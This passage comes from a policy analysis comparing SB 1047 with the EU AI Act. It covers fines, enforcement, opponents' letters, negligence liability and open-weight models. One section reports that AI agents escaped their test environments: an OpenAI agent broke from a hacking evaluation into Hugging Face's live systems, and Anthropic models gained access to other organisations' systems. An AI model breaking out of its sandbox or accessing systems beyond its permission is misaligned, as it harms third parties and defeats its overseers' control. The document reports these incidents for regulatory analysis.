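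On these assumptions, SB 1047 would cost a company of this size more than the largest European fine only if damages exceeded $580 million, a little above the bill's $500 million threshold for critical harm.

The size of the company changes this greatly. A start-up with $100 million of turnover and the same model would face a European maximum of €15 million, while its maximum penalty in California would still be $20 million. For a conglomerate with $400 billion of turnover, the European maximum would be $12 billion. The Act's maximum fine grows with the turnover of the whole business, including parts unrelated to AI, whereas SB 1047's grew only with the cost of training the model. If companies cared mainly about the largest possible fine, the biggest ones should have fought the Act much harder than SB 1047.

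But a company also has to consider how likely each outcome is. To use invented numbers, the $20 billion company might see a 2% chance of the full European fine and a 0.1% chance of owing $3 billion in damages. The expected cost is then $12 million for the fine and $3 million for the damages. The company might still worry more about the damages, because a fine of 3% of turnover is unlikely to ruin it, while a catastrophe can be of any size, and a $50 billion one could bankrupt it. So the maximum amounts alone aren't enough to determine which law a company had more reason to fear.

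### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The EU has postponed some of the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while that change was being negotiated, says the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

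That same month, the Commission took its first step by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests followed several hacking incidents. In July, an OpenAI agent had broken out of an internal test of its hacking ability and into Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

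In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, which may overstate what the Commission had done. Hardwareluxx pointed out that the Commission had only asked for information and had not found a breach. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, also told reporters that formal investigations were a possible later step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

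Virkkunen told them the Commission had just sent the two companies more questions. Both had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. She also said the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55's wording on evaluation doesn't mention outside experts, so a company could dispute her reading.

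*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act does apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

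Article 55 helps the Commission because it requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its use. But the Act applies to companies that place models on the market, and a model that escapes from a laboratory may not count as placed on the market. The attack on Hugging Face also came a few weeks before the Commission could impose fines, which might give OpenAI another defence. SB 1047 would have left less room for the argument about market placement, because its duties began before training and its rule on incident reports did not depend on release.

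Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check those declarations. One of the nonprofits, Pour Demain, had already judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Lawfare reports that the group recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

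## Which provisions of SB 1047 did its opponents attack?

In their letters, opponents attacked SB 1047's compliance duties as well as its liability. They most often complained that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse of their models, that the bill's standards were vague, and that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate frontier models. The last complaint would apply to any California bill on the subject, with or without liability.

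### The letters

The most persistent opponent was a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce. Eight associations signed its first letter, on March 26, 2024 (CCIA, 2024), and ten signed its letter of May 8 (SIIA, 2024). The coalition wrote again in June and repeated its objections in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* of August 23, before the Assembly vote. On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other organisations asked Newsom to veto the bill.

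Other opponents wrote mostly in August. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 to a letter in which Wiener had called its criticism misleading. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 6. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 22. NetChoice (2024) published a joint letter from eight business and policy groups, which R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) dates to August 27. SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association asked for a veto on August 30.

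In the table below, "yes" means the authors specifically objected to that feature, and brackets give the version of the bill they were addressing. "Misuse" means responsibility for harm that other people cause with a model. "State law" includes Andreessen Horowitz's argument that the bill would unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce.

| Letter, 2024 | Misuse | Duties before training | Shutdown | Cloud checks | Vague or missing standards | State agency | Perjury | Open models | State law |
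|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber coalition, March 26 (March 20 text) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chamber coalition, May 8 (April 30 text) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 (July text) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NVCA, August 6 (July text, but quotes March) | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
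| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, August 22 (August text) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Chamber coalition, August 23 (August text) | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Joint letter, August 27 (August text) | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| SIIA and Consumer Technology Association, August 30 (final text) | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Chamber coalition, September 6 (final text) | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |

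Several companies also wrote under their own names, but published accounts of their letters are much less specific. Google's head of AI policy, Alice Friend, told assemblymembers in June that the bill would hurt innovation without doing much about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a reposted news story. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* (2024) quoted Google's warning that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Neither statement, as reported, identifies a provision. LAist also mentioned a lengthy letter from Microsoft to lawmakers but didn't quote it. Meta's June letter focused on open models, and OpenAI argued in August that frontier models should be regulated at the federal level.

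More than 130 start-up founders signed their own letter, organised by Y Combinator. *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (Local News Matters, 2024) reported their claim that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". They also claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", which Wiener called false. The bill required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, so they risked criminal charges for lying, not for failing to foresee misuse.

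### Six months of letters from the Chamber coalition

The coalition wrote before and after the main amendments, so its letters show which of its complaints the legislature resolved. In March, its longest argument was about a decision that developers had to make before training. At that time, the bill offered lighter duties to a developer that could rule out any "hazardous capability", meaning an ability to help cause a catastrophe. The developer had to allow for later modifications by outside experts and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

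The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that a developer couldn't train a model until it had ruled out dangerous capabilities, but couldn't know the model's capabilities without training it. The coalition was partly right, because it was almost impossible to qualify for the lighter duties before training. But the bill didn't ban training. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, a developer that couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities could still train the model if it first put safeguards in place, such as cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol. It had to hold off only if an unreasonable risk remained.

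By the end of April, the legislature had renamed the decision a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. In its May letter, the coalition called this "a distinction without a difference" because the test and the consequences of failing it were nearly the same. The coalition also objected that the new text expressly allowed punitive damages. It criticized a compliance duty that would require developers to send monthly updates, with no end date, to employees who had anonymously reported a problem.

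The coalition repeated the catch-22 argument in June, and this time it led to an amendment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quoted the argument, agreed that developers were in an impossible position, and proposed deleting the exemption. But the committee also thought it made little sense to exempt any model above the compute threshold, so it proposed that every developer of a covered model write a safety protocol and assess the risks, which gave some developers more compliance duties than before.

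In the August alert, the coalition acknowledged that recent amendments had dealt with perjury and the timing of training. It no longer mentioned the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office to review developers' certifications and issue guidance, which the legislature had dropped by then. It had also stopped objecting to incident reports. In the spring it had complained that developers must report "unsafe behavior" without knowing what "unsafe" meant. By early June the bill no longer contained that phrase, but it still required the reports.

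The coalition also stopped complaining about the size of the fines, which is harder to explain. In March and May it had warned that fines of 10% and 30% of a model's development cost could reach "many millions". The final bill applied those percentages only to the cost of computing power, which made the fines smaller but still substantial. Perhaps the coalition dropped the complaint to save space, since the August alert was much shorter than the spring letters. If so, its members apparently thought other complaints were more likely to persuade legislators.

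Six complaints appear in all four letters in the table: misuse by others, shutdown, cloud checks, vagueness, the effect on open models, and the need for federal action. In March, the coalition began its detailed objections with vague standards and raised misuse later, but in August and September it put "untenable liability risks" first.

The coalition's description of that liability also became more extreme. In March, it warned that developers "may be held liable" for uses they couldn't control. By September, it was comparing them to the designer of an engine who is "automatically liable" for a dangerous car that someone else builds around it, even if nothing was wrong with the engine. The coalition was describing something close to strict liability just as the legislature adopted reasonable care, the standard of negligence law.

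### The checks on cloud customers

The coalition was the only author in the table to attack the checks on cloud customers. Under the March text, the operator of a very large computing cluster had to collect a customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number. The operator also had to judge whether the customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, repeat these checks every year, and keep the records for seven years.

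One of the coalition's objections was that several companies might "operate" the same cluster. One might own the machines, another might own the software that ran them, and a third might control the part it rented. The bill didn't say which of them had to check the customer, and the committee's June draft still didn't define "operate". This was a reasonable complaint about drafting, and a definition could have fixed the problem without weakening the rule.

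In May, the coalition added that the checks would duplicate federal work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already directed federal agencies to develop customer checks for cloud companies, so operators might have to follow two similar sets of rules. By September, the coalition also warned that the checks violated customers' privacy and that customers would leave American cloud providers as a result.

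The privacy objection is weaker than it sounds because the duty applied only to customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model. A hospital that rented servers to store patient records or run an ordinary chatbot would have used far too little to trigger the checks. A customer that did have to explain its plans would have been spending so much that the cloud company would normally know a good deal about it anyway.

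It's difficult to tell how much cloud companies cared. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all have large cloud businesses, may have been content to let trade associations make this argument. Andreessen Horowitz and the venture capital association had less reason to make it, because the duty fell on companies that rent out computing power, not on start-ups that buy it.

### Complaints about wording that had already gone

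In the August alert and again in September, the coalition objected that a cloud operator would have to predict whether a customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model". That was the bill's wording in March. In amendments published for its June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced "deploy" with "train", and the final bill also referred to training. When the coalition asked for a veto, it was therefore quoting language that had been replaced more than two months earlier.

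The coalition's objection was stronger against the March bill than against the one on Newsom's desk. The March bill required operators to predict whether a customer would deploy a covered model, which is harder than predicting whether the customer would train one. A model may be put into use months after training and on another company's machines. Training a covered model requires an enormous amount of computing power in one place, and the operator can see that a customer is buying it. The operator might still be wrong about the purpose, but it would have more evidence.

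NVCA's August 6 letter was even more out of date. It quoted a requirement from the March text that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. By June the legislature had replaced that phrase with "reasonable assurance", and the June amendments then removed the hazardous capability test entirely. NVCA also placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, although the same amendments had moved it to the Government Operations Agency. The letter's figures for the fines were also outdated, given as a share of total development cost excluding labour.

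The current text was easy to find. Four days earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had quoted it and correctly described the fines as a share of the cost of computing power. NVCA seems instead to have reused the coalition's March letter. Both letters contain the same complaint, word for word, about a person who removes "all the protections that a developer adds to a model", and several other sentences are nearly identical.

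Some of the objections in NVCA's letter still applied to the bill. The penalty of perjury, for instance, remained in it until later that month. NVCA's members may also have sincerely held the views they borrowed. But the letter is evidence only that venture capitalists were willing to endorse the coalition's objections, not that they had read the July bill and reached the same conclusions themselves.

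Even when opponents addressed the current text, they sometimes misdescribed it. In September, the coalition claimed that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include "automated phishing campaigns", in which software sends fraudulent messages to trick people into revealing passwords. A phishing campaign would have counted only if it led to a catastrophe as severe as the others in the definition. The joint letter complained that the $100 million threshold relied on an average market price for cloud computing, which would be nearly impossible to determine because large buyers negotiate their own discounts. That is a fair point about the market, but the bill let the developer reasonably estimate the price.

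The joint letter made a more defensible claim that some of SB 1047's mandates went further than the EU AI Act. It gave no examples, but the annual audit, the shutdown capability and the cloud checks would all have qualified.

### How much the letters reveal about motive

The table covers six authors, counting each once however many letters it sent. Five objected to responsibility for misuse, five to vague or missing standards, and five to state regulation. Three objected to the shutdown rules, and three to the effect on open models. By this count, liability was one of the main complaints, but it was no more common than complaints about standards or state regulation.

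The authors weren't independent of one another, so even this count exaggerates how widely each view was held. NVCA signed the coalition's September letter. SIIA signed the coalition's spring letters before writing its own, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both the joint letter and three of the coalition's letters. Many authors also cited the same members of Congress, who had their own concerns. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote on August 19 that the amendments had improved the bill but that "substantial problems" remained with its basic construction.

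Policy groups also wrote letters in June. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) warned that the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier, and ALEC Action (2024), a conservative advocacy group, said that developers could face both criminal and civil liability. These groups would not have had to comply with the bill, so their letters are better evidence of which arguments were circulating than of what companies feared.

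Counting is also difficult because opponents used "liability" loosely. Under the heading "SB 1047 creates new civil liability" in its letter, Andreessen Horowitz listed cybersecurity measures, safety protocols, annual reviews and audits, which are compliance duties, along with the fines and court orders that would enforce them. The firm also argued that these went beyond existing tort law. Much of what it described was the cost of complying with rules, although the heading suggests a concern with paying for harm.

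The complaint about vague standards could likewise have come from a company that feared damages or from one that only disliked paperwork. SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association argued that nobody yet had reliable ways to measure the risk of a frontier model being misused. If that was true, a developer would have struggled to write an adequate test plan, and a court would have struggled to decide afterwards whether the developer had been careful.

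The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the clearest counterexample to the claim that liability drove the opposition. In its letter, the chamber called the bill premature, objected that it duplicated federal efforts, and warned that developers of open-source models might find its requirements impossible to meet. The letter doesn't mention liability, but it is only about two pages long, and the chamber could have left out other concerns.

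Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, thought liability was the real reason for the opposition. He told LAist that "liability is alien to tech" and that companies were frightened of being held to the standards other industries already meet. As a sponsor, he had an interest in making the opposition look self-serving. LAist itself reported that opponents had emphasised testing requirements and the compliance costs for start-ups and small businesses.

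Letters to legislators are meant to win votes, however, and citing harm to a sympathetic group helps. Few start-ups would have trained a model expensive enough for the bill to cover, although many feared losing access to open models released by larger companies. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented themselves as defending "the little guy" while both owned stakes in OpenAI. The bill's registered opponents in June also included the Flasher Barricade Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance. Neither was likely to train a frontier model, so their opposition probably reflects the Chamber's ability to recruit allies more than the content of the bill.

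The demand for federal action is just as hard to interpret, because some companies may really have preferred a single national law, while others may have expected Congress to do nothing. Wiener told start-up founders that he had no confidence in federal action and noted that the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order, which several of the letters relied on. No amendment to a California bill could have satisfied an opponent who objected to state regulation itself. In September, the coalition wrote that there had been "no fixing this bill", which suggests that by then it wasn't asking for changes.

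Lobbying records don't settle this question either. Transformer reported that the Assembly Judiciary Committee listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless amended, and Meta as having "concerns". It also found that Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were either lobbying against the bill or belonged to associations that were, but cautioned that members don't always share an association's views. Transformer gave no spending figures, and California's disclosure forms would help little because they report an employer's total lobbying costs and the bills it lobbied on without dividing the costs by bill.

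It is also unclear why opponents left some provisions alone. LAist noticed that in their long letters, Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections. In March and May, the Chamber coalition did not object to a rule requiring developers to publish uniform prices for access to their models, though it would have limited their freedom to give favoured customers discounts. Opponents may not have minded these provisions, or they may have thought that attacking them would look bad.

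## Did the duty of reasonable care create new liability?

The standard of care in SB 1047's final text for deaths, injuries and property damage was close to the one California already applied to everyone. But the bill would also have given the state its own right to sue, and in those suits developers would have had a duty to protect strangers from a user's crime. Whether they already had that duty was an open question. Scott Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz argued publicly in the summer of 2024 about whether the bill created new liability, and each was partly right.

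### The argument between Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz

Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had warned founders that the bill would expose them to liability. Wiener (2024) replied on July 1, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size. He called the bill's own liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow". He wrote that only the attorney general could sue under the bill, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

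Brookings similarly argued in September that developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, so the bill "largely clarifies" what that care means for frontier models.

Wiener and Brookings were defending different versions of the bill. In July it still required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and the legislature changed the standard to reasonable care only in August. Brookings thought the older phrase probably demanded more of developers, but courts have applied reasonable care for centuries. The change therefore strengthened Wiener's earlier claim about existing law.

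His description of enforcement was too narrow. According to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, the bill then let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe. The final text would still have let the state seek damages for harm far smaller than a catastrophe.

Andreessen Horowitz answered on August 2 that existing liability was limited. It argued that contracts govern most software use and that courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties to a contract. It quoted *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision. On that view, much of the liability in the bill was new.

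Software developers' liability is limited, but they are not immune. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that tort liability applies by default unless a law removes it, and no law does so for software. Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it doesn't cover software in general.

### How negligence law would treat a weapon attack

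Suppose a company offers a chatbot to the public. An attacker with some training in chemistry uses it to solve a production problem that he couldn't solve alone. He makes a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station. Dozens of people die, and the police close the surrounding streets for a month. The injured passengers sue the company for negligence.

The passengers first have to show that the company owed them a duty of care. According to Lawfare, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and the duty doesn't come from a contract. The passengers never accepted the chatbot's terms of service, so those terms can't bar their claims. The company would answer that American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The passengers would reply that the company did more than stand by, because it built the tool and supplied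 it to the attacker. California's general rule favours the passengers, but courts can make exceptions to it.

The next element is breach, a failure to take reasonable care. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. A real jury would not have exact numbers, but suppose a better filter on chemistry questions would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The filter would have prevented $5 million of expected harm, so leaving it out looks careless. If it would have cut the risk by only a tenth, it would have prevented $1 million of expected harm, and a careful company might have spent the money on something else.

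The passengers must also prove causation, meaning that they would not have been harmed if the company had taken reasonable care. Showing that the model helped the attacker is not enough. If he could have got the same help from a textbook or a rival's chatbot, the passengers' claim would probably fail even if the company had run no tests. A company that skipped a test could also argue that the test would have missed the problem.

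The company could also blame the attacker, because courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as the legal cause of an injury and free an earlier careless party from paying damages. They are less likely to do so when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a storage company that leaves explosives in an unlocked shed can't easily blame the thief. A developer that never tested whether its model could help make chemical weapons would be in a similar position, particularly if its own staff had warned of this risk.

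The company might be liable even if it had never released the model. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that strict product liability applies only to companies that sell or distribute a defective product. But negligence law also covers careless development and storage, as Lawfare notes, so the passengers could sue if the attacker had stolen the model from a badly guarded server.

In April 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce's news service summarised the chamber's view that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm (CalChamber, 2024). Negligence law already makes that user liable. The dispute is over whether the developer should be liable too, which matters because a user who poisons a railway station, for example, is unlikely to be able to pay billions of dollars in damages.

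The economic loss rule would exclude some of the attack's victims. A café inside the police cordon that lost a month's sales, but suffered no injury or property damage, generally couldn't recover those sales in negligence. A business that had paid for the chatbot and lost access to it during the investigation would normally have to rely on its contract. Andreessen Horowitz's argument holds for these losses, but it has little bearing on the dead and injured passengers.

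The argument is stronger for cyberattacks. SB 1047 treated $500 million of "damage" from an attack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm, but it didn't specify whether damage included lost business, which is much of the cost of a blackout. If a court had let the state claim those losses, the bill would have gone well beyond ordinary negligence.

### Lawsuits over what users did

Several recent lawsuits test parts of this reasoning, although none concerns a weapon of mass destruction. One group arose from a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman alleges in one suit that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that the company couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In November 2026, OpenAI also asked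 the court to dismiss amended suits from survivors and victims' families (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

A case filed in San Francisco in April 2026 more strongly alleges that OpenAI knew about the danger. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of the complaint by "Jane Doe", whose former boyfriend stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account, and that an employee restored it the next day. She also says she later warned OpenAI about him, and that it called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. If she can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. The passengers in the railway station would have a harder case if no system had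 flagged their attacker.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. In April 2026, a federal judge let his estate continue its suit against OpenAI while his mother's estate pursued another in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI owed Soelberg or his mother a duty of care.

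These cases support Wiener's claim that developers can face lawsuits over their users' crimes even without SB 1047. OpenAI's defence in Florida also supports Andreessen Horowitz's claim that existing liability has limits, since OpenAI denies that it had any duty to warn. The bill would probably not have helped these plaintiffs much, because it gave injured people no new right to sue and was aimed at much larger disasters.

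### What the bill would have added

In a state lawsuit over the station attack, SB 1047 would have settled whether the company had to guard against criminals. The version the California Legislature passed required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a model from "causing or materially enabling" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical weapon, which almost always involve a criminal.

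The phrase "materially enabling" might also have weakened the company's argument about causation. The supportive *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. But a court might have decided that a model materially enables an attack if it makes the attack much quicker or easier, even if the attacker would eventually have succeeded without it.

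The bill would have added the state as a plaintiff while preserving existing claims, so the company could have faced both the passengers' suits and the state's suit over the same attack. Wiener was right that a power held only by the attorney general is narrower than a right held by every injured person, but a developer would have had to count the new liability on top of the old.

The March version also addressed private suits. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would have required the proposed Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions for suits by people injured by an AI model's hazardous capability. The legislature later removed the division from the bill.

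Courts in negligence cases already consider what similar companies do, so the bill's comparison between a developer's protocol and those of its rivals was not new. But published protocols would have made the comparison much easier.

Andreessen Horowitz also worried about official guidelines for open-source models, which the July text would have allowed an advisory committee to write. It argued that courts often use even non-binding guidelines as "indicators of what is or isn't reasonable". A developer might therefore follow every binding rule and still lose a lawsuit because it had ignored a non-binding guideline.

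The bill's only change to punitive damages would have been to let the state seek them. California already allows them in ordinary tort cases if the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and the bill referred to the section of the Civil Code that sets this standard. A developer that was merely careless would not have owed them.

The ban on liability waivers would have removed some of the contractual protection that Andreessen Horowitz described, but it would not have affected the passengers, who had no contract with the company.

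### Would developers have been "automatically liable"?

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies extended an older complaint when they called developers "automatically liable" for what others built with their models. In April, Chamber of Progress (2024) objected to "third-party, after-the-fact liability", which it thought would force developers to imagine increasingly far-fetched misuse. In August, eight California Democrats in Congress complained that developers could not "completely control what end users do with their products", Platformer reported.

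Under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to prove a violation, whereas liability would be automatic under the strict liability that Weil favours. The company in the station case would have had a good defence, even though the attacker succeeded, if it had tested its model carefully, added sensible safeguards and followed its protocol.

The bill excluded cases like the coalition's car engine example. Harm didn't count if a model was combined with other software and did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause the harm. If the model did contribute, the main issue would have been whether its developer had taken reasonable care.

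The coalition's other example was a stranger who trains a developer's model further on data about chemical or nuclear weapons. The coalition was right that the developer would have kept some responsibility, because the developer's tests had to account for later modifications. But it overstated this responsibility by claiming that the developer would have to guarantee what the stranger did. The developer only had to take reasonable precautions against such modifications.

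The coalition also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if its developer couldn't rule out a catastrophe. Under negligence law it can be. Carmakers, for example, sell cars knowing that some drivers will kill people with them. But the more people a model might help to kill, the lower the probability of catastrophe a careful developer would accept, and the bill didn't specify what probability was acceptable.

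One provision gives the coalition's claim some support. The bill banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and unlike several of the duties around it, this ban didn't mention reasonable care. On a strict reading, a developer could have broken the law by releasing a model even if it had run every test a careful company would have run and all of them had missed a dangerous capability. A court would probably have judged the risk by what a careful developer could have known, but the text didn't require it to.

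The March version of the bill protected developers from some honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly concluded in good faith that its model was safe would still have counted as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it met the other requirements. The final bill had no such protection. The coalition didn't raise this in its August or September letters, though it would have been a better argument than the one about the engine.

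### Why a small legal change could alarm a company

A bill can greatly increase a developer's expected liability without changing the standard of care. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer sees a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its carelessness will contribute to an attack that does $10 billion in damage. If its lawyers think there is a 20% chance that courts would make it pay for a user's crime, its expected liability is $2 million a year. If a new statute raises that chance to 90%, the figure becomes $9 million. If the lawyers had already put the chance at 85%, the statute would add only $500,000 a year.

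This may explain why Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about whether the bill created liability. Someone who thinks existing law clearly covers misuse will see the bill as a clarification, while someone who expects to persuade a court otherwise will see it as new liability.

The average cost also understates the problem, because the possible losses are so large. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) warns that the damage could be catastrophic if a thief steals an advanced system and uses it to speed up work on a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Companies normally insure against rare losses, but policies have limits. A developer with $500 million of cover would have to pay 95% of a $10 billion judgment itself. Insurers also rely heavily on past claims to set prices, and they have little claims data on chemical attacks involving AI.

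Smaller companies have less reason for this fear because bankruptcy limits what their owners can lose. A $10 billion judgment against a start-up worth $1 billion costs its owners no more than a $1 billion judgment, because either would wipe out the company. The prospect of enormous damages should therefore have worried the richest developers most, even though the bill's opponents talked a great deal about start-ups. Chen et al. conclude from an economic analysis that extreme harms can make full liability impractical, and that rules which limit the risk directly can work better.

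Juries add to the uncertainty because they judge a developer's precautions after a disaster, when a precaution the developer didn't know it would need may seem obvious. In April 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, but said the word appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that the bill might be hard to interpret.

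Andreessen Horowitz argued that lawsuits might eventually settle what the bill's terms meant, but that the uncertainty would discourage development until then. This was a legitimate concern, although developers face much the same uncertainty under ordinary negligence law. The August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" should have reduced the bill's uncertainty.

A lawsuit can hurt a company even if the company wins, because in discovery each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff. Jane Doe's case depends partly on why an OpenAI employee restored her stalker's account, so her lawyers would have good reason to request any internal messages about that decision. In a case about a weapon, discovery could reveal failed safety tests and warnings from staff. *Catastrophic Liability* describes developers' practices as often highly opaque, so there may be a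 lot that outsiders haven't seen. SB 1047 would have made less difference to discovery than to damages, because private plaintiffs can already seek such records.

Ramakrishnan expects tort law to be the main legal control on frontier AI until pre-release regulation becomes stronger, but he doesn't think tort law is adequate. In a conclusion published by The ALI Adviser, he calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, at a time when society depends on developers to discover the risks of their models. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce those risks. That would give developers more compliance duties and expose some of the same information a lawsuit would, but before anyone had been hurt.

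## Why did shutdown and modified copies worry developers of open models?

What counts as reasonable care depends partly on what a developer can still do after releasing a model, and the developer of an open-weight model can do very little. Early versions of SB 1047 seemed to require developers to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. The legislature fixed this but kept a rule that made developers partly responsible for what other people did to their models.

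### What a developer gives up when it publishes a model

A model's weights are numbers stored in files. A company that keeps those files private can read users' requests, block someone who asks for help with a nerve agent, and add a filter when it finds a gap. Once it publishes the files, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the company's knowledge. The company can take the files off its website, but it can't delete other people's copies or make those people install a safer version.

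Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can easily remove that training from a published model, according to Understanding AI's July 2024 article *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. The developer can't restore the refusals in a copy it doesn't hold.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection illustrated how little fine-tuning it takes to change a model. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. OpenAI said its models began to behave differently after 50 to 100 examples of fine-tuning, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million. These figures suggest that the computing power used for fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much riskier the model has become. They don't show that anyone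 could build a weapons assistant with so little fine-tuning, because a change in behaviour need not be a dangerous one.

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that open weights can also make a model safer, because they let outsiders find its vulnerabilities and help fix them. The alliance promotes open AI development, and its members include Meta and IBM.

### How the wording changed

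The legislature rewrote the rules on shutdown and on modified copies several times in 2024. The table gives the main versions.

| Text | What a full shutdown had to stop | Which fine-tuned copies stayed tied to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | The model and all copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" | All of them |
| June 5 | Copies held by the original developer or a cloud operator, except some under standard licences | Those fine-tuned with up to 25% of the original computing power |
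| Committee's June amendments | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled | Those fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations |
| Final | Training, and models and derivatives the developer controlled | Those fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million |

The California Legislature's April text did not specify which "person" it meant, so read literally, it could have required a developer to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop. The AI Alliance objected that developers lose control of a model once someone downloads it, and that the bill didn't explain how a shutdown would then work. The Alliance's statement is undated but discusses an exemption that the legislature removed in June.

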